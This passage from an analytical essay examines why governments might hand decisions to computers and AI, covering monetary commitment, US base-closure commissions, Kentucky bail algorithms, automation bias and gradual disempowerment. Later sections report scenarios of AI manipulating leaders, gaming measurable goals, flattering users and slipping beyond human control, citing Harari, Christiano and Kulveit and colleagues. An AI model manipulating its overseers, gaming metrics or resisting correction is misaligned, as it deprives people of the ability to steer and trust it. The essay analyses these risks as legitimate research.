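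*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) offers some evidence that failures can stay hidden from the public. Niu finds that between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the size of their AI sectors. Niu attributes this to such administrations absorbing errors internally, before the public can dispute them. The same pattern would appear if well-run governments made fewer errors, and we can't determine which explanation is right from a count of public incidents.

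Small failures are even less likely to leave a record. *Automated (Un)accountability* (Izdebski, 2022), a Polish lawyer's account of government software in Central and Eastern Europe, describes officials who use computer systems as an excuse in everyday matters such as enrolling children in kindergartens. A parent who is told that the computer has refused their child a place may complain to a clerk or look for another kindergarten, but nobody opens a public inquiry into who wrote the rule.

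## What else would a leader gain, and what would be given up?

A leader who doubts that a computer will protect her from blame may have other reasons to let it decide. Doing so might make her promises more believable, reduce her reliance on officials she can't trust, or help her answer a charge of favouritism. But she would also give up powers that help politicians stay in office.

### Promises that are hard to break

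A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the person who made it can no longer easily break it. Governments need such promises because people act on what they expect a government to do later. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and workers and firms agree on wages that assume it. The government can then gain by breaking its word, since unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and may raise employment for a while.

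*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always chooses the best policy for the moment can do worse in the long run than one that follows a rule. This can happen even if everybody agrees on the aim and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. The reason, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, is that people, unlike the weather, respond to what they expect policymakers to do. For example, workers who expect inflation ask for higher wages.

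In an invented example, π is inflation in per cent and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. The cost to the government is

½π² − 4(π − πᵉ)

where the first term is the harm that inflation does and the second is the benefit of surprising people.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | −8 (a gain) |
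| 4% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 16 |

The government's loss is smallest at 4% inflation, whatever people expect. People know this, so they expect 4%, nobody is surprised, and the loss is 8. The loss would be zero if the government could convince people to expect zero inflation and then deliver it.

One solution is to give the decision to someone who is less tempted to break the promise. *"Rules Rather Than Discretion" After Twenty Five Years* summarises research showing that a government can reduce inflation by appointing central bankers whose preferences differ from those of society. If the banker in the example gives surprise inflation a weight of 1 instead of 4, she chooses 1% inflation, people expect it, and the government's loss falls from 8 to 0.5. González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, calls this problem the basic economic reason for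 making central banks independent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior does better when her subordinate shares her aims, but here a delegate who fully shared the government's aims would break the promise too.

Politicians have also handed decisions to formulas. Before 1972, US Social Security benefits did not rise automatically with prices. Congress raised them from time to time, and the Institute for Policy Innovation, a think tank, says party and presidential politics led to dramatic increases. By 1988, programmes that made up more than a third of the federal budget had some form of automatic adjustment for inflation.

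Indexation took away politicians' chance to vote for popular increases just before an election. Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, studied six areas, including food stamps, the minimum wage and congressional pay, to find out why they accepted this. He concluded that they wanted to avoid blame, a motive he had described two years earlier. Indexation therefore shows that politicians will limit their own choices, but not that they did so to make a promise believable.

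The choice of formula still matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Automatic Cost of Living Adjustments* explains that if a price index overstates inflation, benefits grow too fast and tax brackets rise too far. The Institute for Policy Innovation reported in the late 1990s that lowering the US index by one percentage point would cut the federal deficit by $652.8 billion over ten years. The statisticians who design such an index can affect spending more than most legislators do.

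### The base closure commissions

Members of Congress limited their own power in a more elaborate way to close military bases. In 1977, after large closures, Congress passed a law that required long studies before any major closure, which opponents could challenge in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, this effectively stopped the Defense Department from closing any sizeable base in the United States. In 1988, Congress created an independent commission to break the deadlock.

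In later rounds, the defense secretary proposed a list of bases to close, and the commission could change it. The president could accept the commission's list whole or send it back. Once he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the entire list within 45 days.

An invented example shows why it mattered that Congress could not amend the list. Suppose the list closes one base in each of 30 of the 435 House districts. Each closure costs its own district 10 and saves every district 0.1. A district with no closure gains 3 from the whole list, while a district with a closure loses 7 overall. If members could amend the list, any of the 30 could ask her colleagues to spare her base. Their districts would each lose only 0.1 in savings, and they might want a favour from her later, so the list could disappear one base at a time. If members have to accept or reject the whole list,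 405 of them have a reason to accept it.

The first four rounds of military base closures covered 451 installations, 97 of them major bases. The Defense Department estimated that the rounds saved about $15.5 billion after costs (Lockwood 2002, *Military Base Closures*). But Congress bound itself for only one set of closures at a time. The authority for the fifth round expired in April 2006. The department asked for another round every year from 2013 to 2017, but had not been given one by April 2019.

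### Can a computer tie a leader's hands?

A computer binds a leader only if she can't reprogram it. In the inflation example, a government that people trust gains 8 by surprising them, so they will believe its promise only if it would lose more than 8 by breaking it. If the government would lose only 1 when the finance minister changes the software, people will expect 4% inflation, just as they would without a computer. Replacing a central banker with a program also removes a safeguard, because a banker who cares about her reputation has her own reasons to refuse the minister's request.

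On 30 June 2020, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, that it is much easier to remove a bias from a program than from a person (transcript in Barmé 2020, *Viral Alarm*). Being able to change code easily helps when a program is unfair, but it makes a promise that relies on the program less believable.

Tang compared code to a law of physics because it determines what a system's users are able to do. Harari added that someone filling in a paper form can tick both "male" and "female", whereas an online form may not let them continue until they have ticked only one. Software can therefore restrict citizens and clerks far more than it restricts a minister who can order a new version.

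A leader could make the software harder to change. A law could require parliament to approve each new version, or a court could hold one of the passwords. Publishing the code would help outsiders notice a change, at least if the program follows a readable formula. But all these safeguards rely on people willing to object, and the same safeguards could protect a written rule just as well.

A commitment can also be too strong. The president's decision in *Colossus* is a disaster because he makes it impossible to reverse. The base closure procedure was safer because both the president and Congress could still stop it.

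### Fewer officials to refuse, leak or take bribes

Software that constrains officials more than it constrains their leader is useful to a leader who distrusts them. When an order passes through many hands, each person has a chance to refuse it, leak it or sell an exception. If carrying out a secret order takes 100 officials, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With ten officials, it is just under 10%.

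Surveillance used to require a huge number of people. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, Harari says Romania's communist-era secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height, but still could not watch everyone all the time. Cameras and phones could now replace the agents, and AI could replace the analysts who read their reports. He says Iran already uses facial recognition to catch women driving without a hijab, and may confiscate their cars. He also thinks AI might remove a weakness of the Soviet system, whose central officials could not process all the information they received.

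Chinese authorities have used computers to watch officials too. A system called Zero Trust searches data on the work and private lives of millions of government workers for signs of corruption. Chen reported in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* that it had helped catch 8,721 officials, although it covered only 30 counties and cities. Officials resisted it, though not necessarily because they were corrupt. In Futurism's *Did it work too well?*, a researcher who worked on the system said it was usually right but not very good at explaining its conclusions. Humans still made the final decision. A ruler who wants such a system needs help from the officials it will watch, at least until it is running.

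Having fewer officials also makes each one more important. A bribed engineer may be able to change every file, whereas a bribed clerk can change one.

### Harari's warning to autocrats

Harari thinks a ruler who replaces officials with a computer could lose power to it. He told Tang that if he wrote a science fiction novel about algorithms taking over, he would set it in the Chinese Communist Party. In his plot, the party lets an algorithm appoint officials in cities and local branches, but not in the Politburo, where appointments are too political. The algorithm tracks the party's 80 million members and learns from experience. Soon nobody understands its choices, but the leaders trust it. If they later change their minds, it is too late, because the algorithm has already chosen all the lower-ranking officials.

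He argued that this could happen more easily in a dictatorship, where only "a handful of people" would have to trust the algorithm, than in a democracy, where millions would. In the later interview, he said that an AI in a dictatorship would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". Even an AI that could manipulate the US president might face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media.

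Harari's argument applies better to reversing a handover to computers than to starting one. Nobody had to convince millions of Dutch citizens before computers began to decide student grants. Harari himself imagines a prime minister who acts on an algorithm's warning of a financial crisis without being able to understand it. But a democracy has more people who can expose a mistake and force a change, as the Dutch parliament did over childcare benefits.

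His Chinese plot also moves too quickly from choosing officials to controlling them. A mayor who owes her job to an algorithm doesn't have to obey it, and the Politburo could still dismiss her. But it would find it very hard to replace her if it had closed its own personnel offices and no longer knew whom to appoint.

Two years before the conversation, Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. The two arguments are compatible, because AI could strengthen a dictatorship against its citizens while making the dictator less secure. Harari says the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates. If so, autocrats have more reason than elected leaders both to want software instead of officials and to fear depending on it.

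### A claim to impartiality

A leader accused of favouring her friends might want a computer to award contracts because it has no friends or relatives of its own to favour. Albania's government used this argument when it named an AI system minister for public tenders. In early 2026, eight Chinese government agencies called for AI to look for signs of bid-rigging and supervise the committees that review bids.

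The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes a case where such software helped. In January 2025, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets, after AI flagged several tenders. They found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pay off members of review committees, and a court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. An agency staff member said there were too many tenders for people to examine them all.

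People may still doubt that a system is impartial if they distrust whoever chose it. The defense secretary appointed the first base closure commission in 1988, which led to complaints of partisanship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures: A Historical Review from 1988 to 1995*. In later rounds, the president appointed the members and the Senate had to approve them. A minister who personally chose the company that built a system for awarding contracts would invite the same complaint.

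An independent review may also change little. In 2005, the Defense Department recommended 190 military base closures and other changes. The commission that reviewed them approved 119 unchanged and 45 with amendments, significantly modified 13 and rejected 13, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures: Highlights of the 2005 BRAC Commission Report*. The department may have proposed only what it expected the commission to accept, or the commission may have deferred to the department. Congress had also settled part of the outcome in advance by ranking military value above cost savings and the effect on local economies.

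A leader can use the choice of criteria to help her supporters. Suppose most of them live in towns with high unemployment. If she has software distribute grants by unemployment rather than population, they will get more money even though the software applies the same rule to every town. There are good reasons to help such towns, so critics would find it hard to prove favouritism. She could also decide where to use the software. The choice of 30 counties and cities for Zero Trust, for example, determined which officials it could expose.

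A leader would struggle to get all of these benefits from the same system. Her promises are believable only if she can't change the software, but she may need to change it to keep control of her officials. She can appear impartial just by convincing people that she isn't controlling its decisions. The secret group in *Gnomon* manages this for a while, but a real leader would lose the benefit as soon as someone exposed her.

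### What politicians would rather keep

Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, modelled which tasks a purely self-interested politician would give to an independent official. In the model, the result of a policy is

y = θ + a

where θ is the policymaker's ability and a is her effort. Voters re-elect a politician if her results are at least as good as they would expect from an average replacement. They expect the same effort from anyone in the post, so effort cancels out and she wins if her ability is above average. Her chance is one half, whatever she delegates.

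Since delegation doesn't affect her chances in this version, she keeps the tasks whose private benefits to her outweigh the effort they take, and hands over the rest. In fuller versions of the model, she also keeps policies that attract campaign contributions and those that move money between groups, because they help her build a winning coalition. She hands over risky policies so that somebody else takes the blame if they fail. Alesina and Tabellini think real governments behave much like this. Politicians keep control of trade policy and most taxing and spending, while central banks run monetary policy and often serve as scapegoats.

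The prediction about risky policies applies less well to computers, because in several experiments people still blamed the person who had relied on one. But a leader can hand a tedious task to a computer even if she keeps all the blame.

A leader would lose credit and patronage by handing over more important decisions. If a formula raises pensions, nobody can claim credit for the increase. If software awards every contract on merit, she has fewer jobs and contracts to give loyal supporters. Harari's fictional party leaders let the algorithm choose local officials but keep the most valuable posts for themselves.

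A leader would also have less room to bargain. A minister who wants to close a hospital can offer the town a new clinic in exchange for its representative's vote, but software that decides only about hospitals has nothing else to offer. Alesina and Tabellini (2008), in *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, conclude that politicians are the better choice when a policy must be flexible or compensate those who lose from it.

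Finally, the leader could no longer make exceptions, either to spare a family from a rule's cruel effects or to favor a friend. Sometimes she might be glad of this, because if everyone knows she can't make exceptions, fewer people will ask for them and she will offend fewer people by refusing.

Leaders sometimes want to keep decisions they ought to give away. According to the same 2008 paper, independent officials are the better choice where powerful interests have a lot at stake. Those interests also have the most reason to pay for campaigns, so a self-interested politician would be especially reluctant to give up such decisions.

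### Which decisions would leaders hand over?

Congress handed over the choice of which military bases to close but kept control of the military construction budget. A member gains little from choosing which district will lose its base, while the construction budget lets members bring projects to their districts. Self-interested leaders may therefore be much readier to give up decisions about who loses than decisions about who gains. This may explain why base closures seem to contradict the prediction that politicians keep control of policies that move money between groups, since closures take jobs from some districts and save money for all the others.

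| Decision | What the leader gains by handing it over | What she gives up | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pension increases | No annual fight over the amount | Credit for generous increases | Hand over, but keep the power to change the formula |
| Interest rates | Public belief in low inflation | The chance of a boost before an election | Hand over, but to people rather than software she controls |
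| Checking tenders for fraud | Fewer bribes among her officials | Some favours for donors | Hand over, but decide which tenders to check |
| Senior appointments | Less lobbying | Rewards for loyalty | Keep |
| Where to build a new hospital | A claim to impartiality | Credit, votes and room to bargain | Keep |

The best candidates for a handover are decisions that come up often, follow a settled rule and earn little gratitude, such as the yearly pension increase. A leader would be much less willing to let a computer choose the site of a new hospital, because she can use that choice to reward a region or win over a rival, and she can appear at the opening. She might still ask the computer for a list of suitable sites, as long as she made the final choice.

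## Could governments lose control of decisions without choosing to?

Governments could lose control of many decisions, even if no leader wants a handover, by letting computers choose which options leaders see. If a minister asks a computer for a list of hospital sites and picks one, the decision is still legally hers. But if she never hears about the sites the computer left out, she has lost part of that decision without meaning to. Officials might also rely on a system's advice until they could no longer manage without it. Fear of rival states might push a government to replace people with AI faster than it thought wise.

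Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs, argued in his 1995 manifesto that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until they depended on the machines too heavily to switch them off. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in a magazine essay in 2000, condemning Kaczynski's crimes but taking the argument seriously. The passage is only a prediction, but researchers have since studied how officials respond to a computer's advice.

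### How advice turns into a decision

Each step towards dependence can be sensible. Officials start to follow a system because its advice is usually good. Managers then ask them to explain why they rejected the advice, but never why they followed it. Officials who rarely judge a case from the beginning get worse at it. Eventually the office stops collecting facts that the system doesn't use, and its leader learns only what the system reports.

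In an invented example, a system makes recommendations on 1,000 benefit claims, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. An experienced official corrects 25 of the 50 but also rejects 10 good recommendations. After years of mostly agreeing with the system, she corrects only 5.

| | Experienced official | After years of little practice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations she corrects | 25 | 5 |
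| Good recommendations she rejects | 10 | 10 |
| Errors if she uses her own judgement | 35 | 55 |
| Errors if she always follows the system | 50 | 50 |

At first, the official's judgement prevents 15 errors. Later, when she is out of practice, it adds five, so her manager could reduce errors by forbidding her to overrule the system. But the office would still make more errors than it did when she was in practice, and it would have nobody left who could notice if the system got worse.

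Some officials already do worse than the system when they overrule it, which gives a government a respectable reason to take away their power to overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decided whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. The judges often overrode the algorithm's recommendations, but 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they did, and most did no better than chance. This doesn't show that the judges had lost their skill through lack of practice, since they may never have been good at predicting which defendants would cause trouble.

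Checking a system's work may not keep officials in practice either. In a 2026 online debate about letting AI run important institutions, one participant argued that people learn to judge difficult work by doing similar work. A reviewer who only chooses between a system's proposals gets no practice writing them, and her reviews may still sound competent long after she has lost the ability.

### Bail in Kentucky

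Advice can change official decisions even when it contains no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. After an arrest, a court officer scored the defendant on a 12-question checklist. For example, a pending case added seven points, and having no verified means of support added one. The officer then phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

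Before June 2011, the officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but there was no official recommendation about how to use this. A new state law then recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while the scoring stayed the same. Judges who disagreed only had to say a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

Albright could therefore separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. Defendants with 13 points counted as moderate risk and got the recommendation, while those with 14 counted as high risk and did not. Albright compared how decisions on each side of this line changed after the law took effect. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, but Albright estimates that they had already been doing so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright concludes that the recommendation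 alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% among defendants near the line. If judges had previously released 30 out of 100 such defendants this way, they would now release 39 to 42.

As a further check, Albright looked at people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors on record. Judges learned nothing new from being told that these people were low risk, but the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

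Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency safer for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake. If the judge keeps that person in jail, nobody can ever know whether release would have been safe. In a simplified version of Albright's model, the judge compares the expected cost of demanding money with the expected cost of not demanding it:

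d·K and m·L

Here d is the chance that a defendant who has to post money stays in jail, and K is the judge's loss from detaining someone. Similarly, m is the chance that a defendant released without money bail commits a crime or misses court, and L is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Suppose d is 0.5, K is 10, m is 0.1 and L is 60. The judge's expected loss is 5 from demanding money (0.5 × 10) and 6 from release (0.1 × 60), so the judge demands money. If an official recommendation lowers L to 40, the expected loss from release falls to 4 and the judge chooses release, even though the defendant is as risky as before.

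This explanation seems to conflict with the American survey experiments in which people blamed a judge no less for following an algorithm. But judges in Kentucky could blame the state legislature, which had made the recommendation, and in the Zurich experiments people shifted more blame onto a person than onto a die. The judges may also have overestimated how much the recommendation would protect them from blame.

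The judges lost some authority, but mainly to politicians. About 90% of defendants scored as low or moderate risk, although judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Recommending release for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, but the legislature set the cutoff at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. The elected legislature thus used the algorithm to increase its own control over judges. Legislators would begin to lose that control without choosing to if they let the software's designers set the cutoff and stopped asking about it.

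Judges also kept much of their freedom. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) gives the 32% as a share of the low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright's estimate before the adjustment was a 50% increase for this group, which would raise the share to 48%. Judges would then still have rejected the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered, even though doing so took only a few words.

### Officials who pick and choose

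The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk-score reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This doesn't contradict Albright's result, because a defendant who would have paid bail goes home whether or not the judge requires it. A large change in the decisions officials sign can therefore have a small effect on what happens to people.

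Officials may also follow advice mainly when they agree with it. In survey experiments published in 2023, participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with evidence that contradicted it. They were not significantly more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which is evidence against automation bias in the sense of deferring more to machines than to people. Participants tended to follow predictions that confirmed what they already believed, including stereotypes, which the researchers called selective adherence. The researchers thought automation bias could still become more common as officials got used to AI.

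Selective adherence can make a neutral system produce unequal results. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants in each of two ethnic groups. A judge who accepts 90% of these recommendations for one group and 60% for the other will release 72 people from the first and 48 from the second. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a risk assessment tool in Kentucky increased racial disparities in release before trial. An official who follows recommendations selectively still makes her own decisions, and she can cite the algorithm to justify some of them.

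*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges returned to normal soon after the election, so they were evidently still able to disregard the algorithm.

By contrast, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop (2020)* cites research which found that people were less prone to automation bias when they had to answer to others. The difference may depend on which mistakes others can see. Being watched gives an official a reason to check the advice if any wrong decision would embarrass her. But a bail judge is embarrassed only by releasing the wrong person, so following advice to detain is the safe choice before an election. The paper also reports that people rely too heavily on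 automated advice when tasks are complex and time is short, and both conditions are found in many government offices.

Training may help people resist automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment? (2026)* compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less susceptible to it. The paper attributes the difference to training in decision-making and in AI, though people who choose a military career may also differ in other ways. It adds that senior commanders' decisions could still lead armed forces to misuse AI, even if its operators judge its advice well.

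This evidence doesn't show officials giving up control to computers. It mostly covers single decisions or a few years, though, and the argument about dependence is about skills that might fade over decades. The judges in Kentucky also heard about each case from another person. Officials would find it harder to disagree with a system that supplied the facts as well as the recommendation.

### What reaches the minister's desk

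Niu compares leaders who rely on AI to Chinese emperors, who had the final say on everything but could not read every report. In what Niu calls the "Chancellor Trap," the people or systems that sort information and draft decisions gain real authority, while the ruler keeps only formal authority.

After a major rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they gave the job to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers but gradually gained the authority to pass on some reports first and delay others. The emperors had only wanted faster delivery, but the eunuchs now decided what the emperor read and therefore which problems he treated as urgent. Official historians complained that the eunuchs had become more powerful than the chancellor.

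An earlier story, from the Qin dynasty, shows how a ruler can stop hearing the truth. The chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted, and after that the others were too frightened to contradict him.

Niu sees modern equivalents in software that searches records, ranks documents, summarises evidence and drafts memos. If approving a polished draft takes five minutes and reconstructing the evidence behind it takes a week, a busy minister will approve the draft. Niu also cites research showing that language models' answers tend to match users' stated opinions, even wrong ones, because developers train the models partly on what human raters like. Even without threats, a minister might therefore hear as little disagreement from her software as the emperor heard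 from his court.

The comparison has limits, because Zhao Gao wanted power for himself, while a program can rank documents badly without any motive. Its mistakes might favour whoever designed or bought it, or nobody at all. Human advisers have also always filtered what leaders see, and software can at least record what it left out. Niu recommends keeping such records and giving staff a formal way to dissent.

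Reading a random sample could help as well. Suppose a department receives 500 complaints a week, and 10 of them concern a serious fault that its software always ranks as unimportant. A minister who reads only the software's top 20 will never see one of those 10. If she reads 20 chosen at random, she has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one that week, and a 98% chance over ten weeks. This would take her an hour or two a week, but it would help only if she still had people who could recognise the fault and correct it.

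### States that need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In its account, governments now serve citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight in wars and staff offices. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. The paper cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need for people helped make states more inclusive and responsive. It also describes mass education as partly a response to the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

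AI could weaken each of these reasons. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and 20% from AI companies, a policy that cuts people's earnings by 10% costs it 8% of its revenue. If the shares were reversed, the same policy would cost it 2%, and it would have much less to lose by neglecting schools or public health. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

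Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated weapons and surveillance would reduce both risks. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which might then become so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

Governments would have strong incentives to hand decisions to AI. It could be cheaper and faster than officials, and a government that relied on people for defence or economic planning might fall behind a rival that used AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist this pressure to be displaced by those who don't.

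Losing control of decisions might look like success for a long time. In one scenario, a country has less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and people still vote. But its politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, and protest has little effect because the government doesn't need people's cooperation. In a worse version, the state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat.

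People who use one institution to protect themselves from another could become dependent on the first. If AI took most jobs, for instance, the government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make citizens depend on the government just when it had stopped depending on them. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

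Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, had made a similar argument six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He predicted that AI would be best at goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can measure complaints and how safe people say they feel. AI could improve both figures by hiding the police's failures and discouraging complaints, without making anyone safer. People would fix such problems at first, but the fixes would eventually become too complicated for them to design. Christiano thought some states might "really put on the brakes" but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He also imagined generals issuing an order and finding that an automated army ignored it.

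*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds an explanation of why governments might not prepare. Visible crises attract attention and money, so the experts who work on slow problems move to emergency work or leave. The government then needs AI even more, but has lost the people who could have challenged AI's decisions. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep applying the values their makers gave them, even after public opinion has changed.

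In Sahoo's simulation, people's ability to govern declines past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt common safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. These figures come from assumptions about how quickly the effects reinforce one another, not from observations of any government. The simulation shows that the argument is internally consistent, but it provides very little evidence about how long the process would take or whether it would happen.

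### Would a state that refused fall behind?

The argument from competition works better for companies than for countries. A company that loses money for a few years usually closes, and a competitor takes its customers. A badly run country can last for decades, because it has land, taxes, an army and neighbours who don't want it to collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the companies that refuse to use AI fail every year, but only 0.2% of the countries that refuse. After 20 years, 36% of those companies would be left, compared with 96% of the countries. If AI-run governments could replace states only after those states were destroyed, they would spread very slowly.

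Supporters of the argument can reply that competition can change a state without destroying it. Its leaders may copy a rival out of fear long before they lose a war, and voters may replace a government that lets the economy stagnate. Companies can push for change too, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those that profit from AI to use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Christiano has said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, because without it people could opt out and live securely on their own property.

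But competition puts more pressure on governments to automate some decisions than others. A country that takes minutes to respond to a missile may lose to one that takes seconds. It loses far less by letting people decide on child benefit or school exams, so it could automate its air defences without automating its courts. Competition would push leaders to automate government as a whole only if human decisions in ordinary offices held back the economy or the army enough for leaders to notice. Kulveit and colleagues say that administrative efficiency would create such pressure, but they don't estimate how much.

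The comparison with oil states is also questionable. Norway was a democracy before it began selling oil, and it still is, so established institutions may survive even if a government finds a source of money besides taxes. However, most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what would happen if the state hardly needed its citizens.

Rival states can also agree on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. Whether such an agreement lasts depends heavily on how soon each side would notice the other cheating. Suppose two states agree to keep people in charge of certain military decisions. A state that secretly breaks the agreement gains 5 units a year until its rival notices. Both then hand these decisions to computers, and each loses 3 units a year compared with keeping the agreement.

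| Years before the rival notices | Gain while cheating | Loss afterwards | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 27 | −22 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 | −6 |
| 4 | 20 | 18 | +2 |

A leader who looks ten years ahead would keep the agreement if she expected cheating to be discovered within three years, but would cheat if she expected discovery to take four. One who cared only about the next election, two years away, might cheat even if she expected discovery after one year, since she would gain 5 and lose only 3 before the vote. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a general or a program chose a target. An agreement on AI would probably need inspectors, or limits on something easier to count, such as computer chips.

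Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) warn in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that one army's use of more independent systems could upset the balance of power and force others into an unsafe race. They think total bans might be hard to introduce and maintain, and that it may be easier to stop such systems from spreading beyond a few advanced countries. They also suggest barring systems above some level of independence from fields such as finance, health care and criminal justice.

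But Chan and colleagues insist that giving decision-making power to such systems is "not inevitable" and would result from collective human decisions. They also discuss the objection that calling technological change inevitable excuses the people who build the systems and removes the reason to regulate them. A minister who says that competition leaves her no choice may be blaming competition, as she might otherwise blame a computer, for a decision she could have made differently.

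This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Chan and colleagues accept that separate groups might each hand over more decisions for their own benefit, and that the danger to everyone might not be large enough to concern any single group. Suppose 50 government agencies each replace their caseworkers with computers for good reasons. People made all 50 decisions, but nobody decided that the country should have no caseworkers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require that any agency was forced. It fails only if someone has both the power to stop the whole process and a reason to use it.

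### Taking decisions back

Gradually handing decisions to computers would be less risky for a government that could easily return them to people. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared a society that relied on AI to one that had delegated its work to 100 billion new employees. The employees would be more powerful than the humans and could stop them from undoing the change. The humans would also have no other way to get the work done. People could become dependent in this way even on AI systems that never resisted them.

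Some writers who discussed deliberate handovers in 2026 were more hopeful. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, distinguished between letting AI make decisions and trusting AI that would be able to betray people. Another writer thought that trustworthy AI might slow technological change after a handover and later give decisions back, and concluded that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. The participant who doubted that reviewing keeps people in practice replied that institutions can formally exist after their staff have lost the skill to run them. If the AI performed well, nothing would reveal the loss, and paying people to stay in practice would look like a waste.

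Past failures offer some evidence that governments can reverse course. England could drop its exam formula within days because teachers' grades were ready to use instead. If the government had stopped asking teachers for grades years earlier, it would have had nothing to replace the formula with.

Almost everyone in this debate expects governments to use more AI, so growing use can't show who is right. An office could learn more by mixing a few deliberately wrong recommendations into the system's output, with safeguards so that no citizen suffered, and recording how many its staff caught each year. A steady fall would support the argument about dependence, especially if new staff who had never worked without the system did worst. The argument would be much weaker if trained staff kept catching the errors. The office could also switch the system off for a week and see how much of their work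 staff could still do.

To test the argument about competition, researchers could follow countries that restrict AI in government. The argument would gain strong support if these countries grew more slowly or became militarily weaker, and then abandoned their restrictions. It would be weaker if they kept up, or if rivals adopted matching limits and followed them. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital. Researchers could then check whether governments that get more of their revenue from AI profits spend less on education or become less responsive to voters. The comparison with oil states predicts they will, but the effect might take a generation to appear, and by then it could be difficult to reverse.

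## Would scientific institutions hand over their own decisions?

Scientific institutions make social decisions of their own. Funding bodies choose which research to pay for, and journals and conferences choose which papers to publish. Both rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge the work. Scientific institutions could hand these decisions to computers. They also build the computer models that politicians cite when they explain a policy, so they could help politicians present a political choice as a computer's finding.

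### Screening grant applications

Most funders known to use AI use it for supporting tasks. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) mentions the Swiss National Science Foundation, which uses it to match applications with reviewers, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which uses it to track the results of research it has funded. Neither system judges applications, though the choice of reviewer can affect who gets funded.

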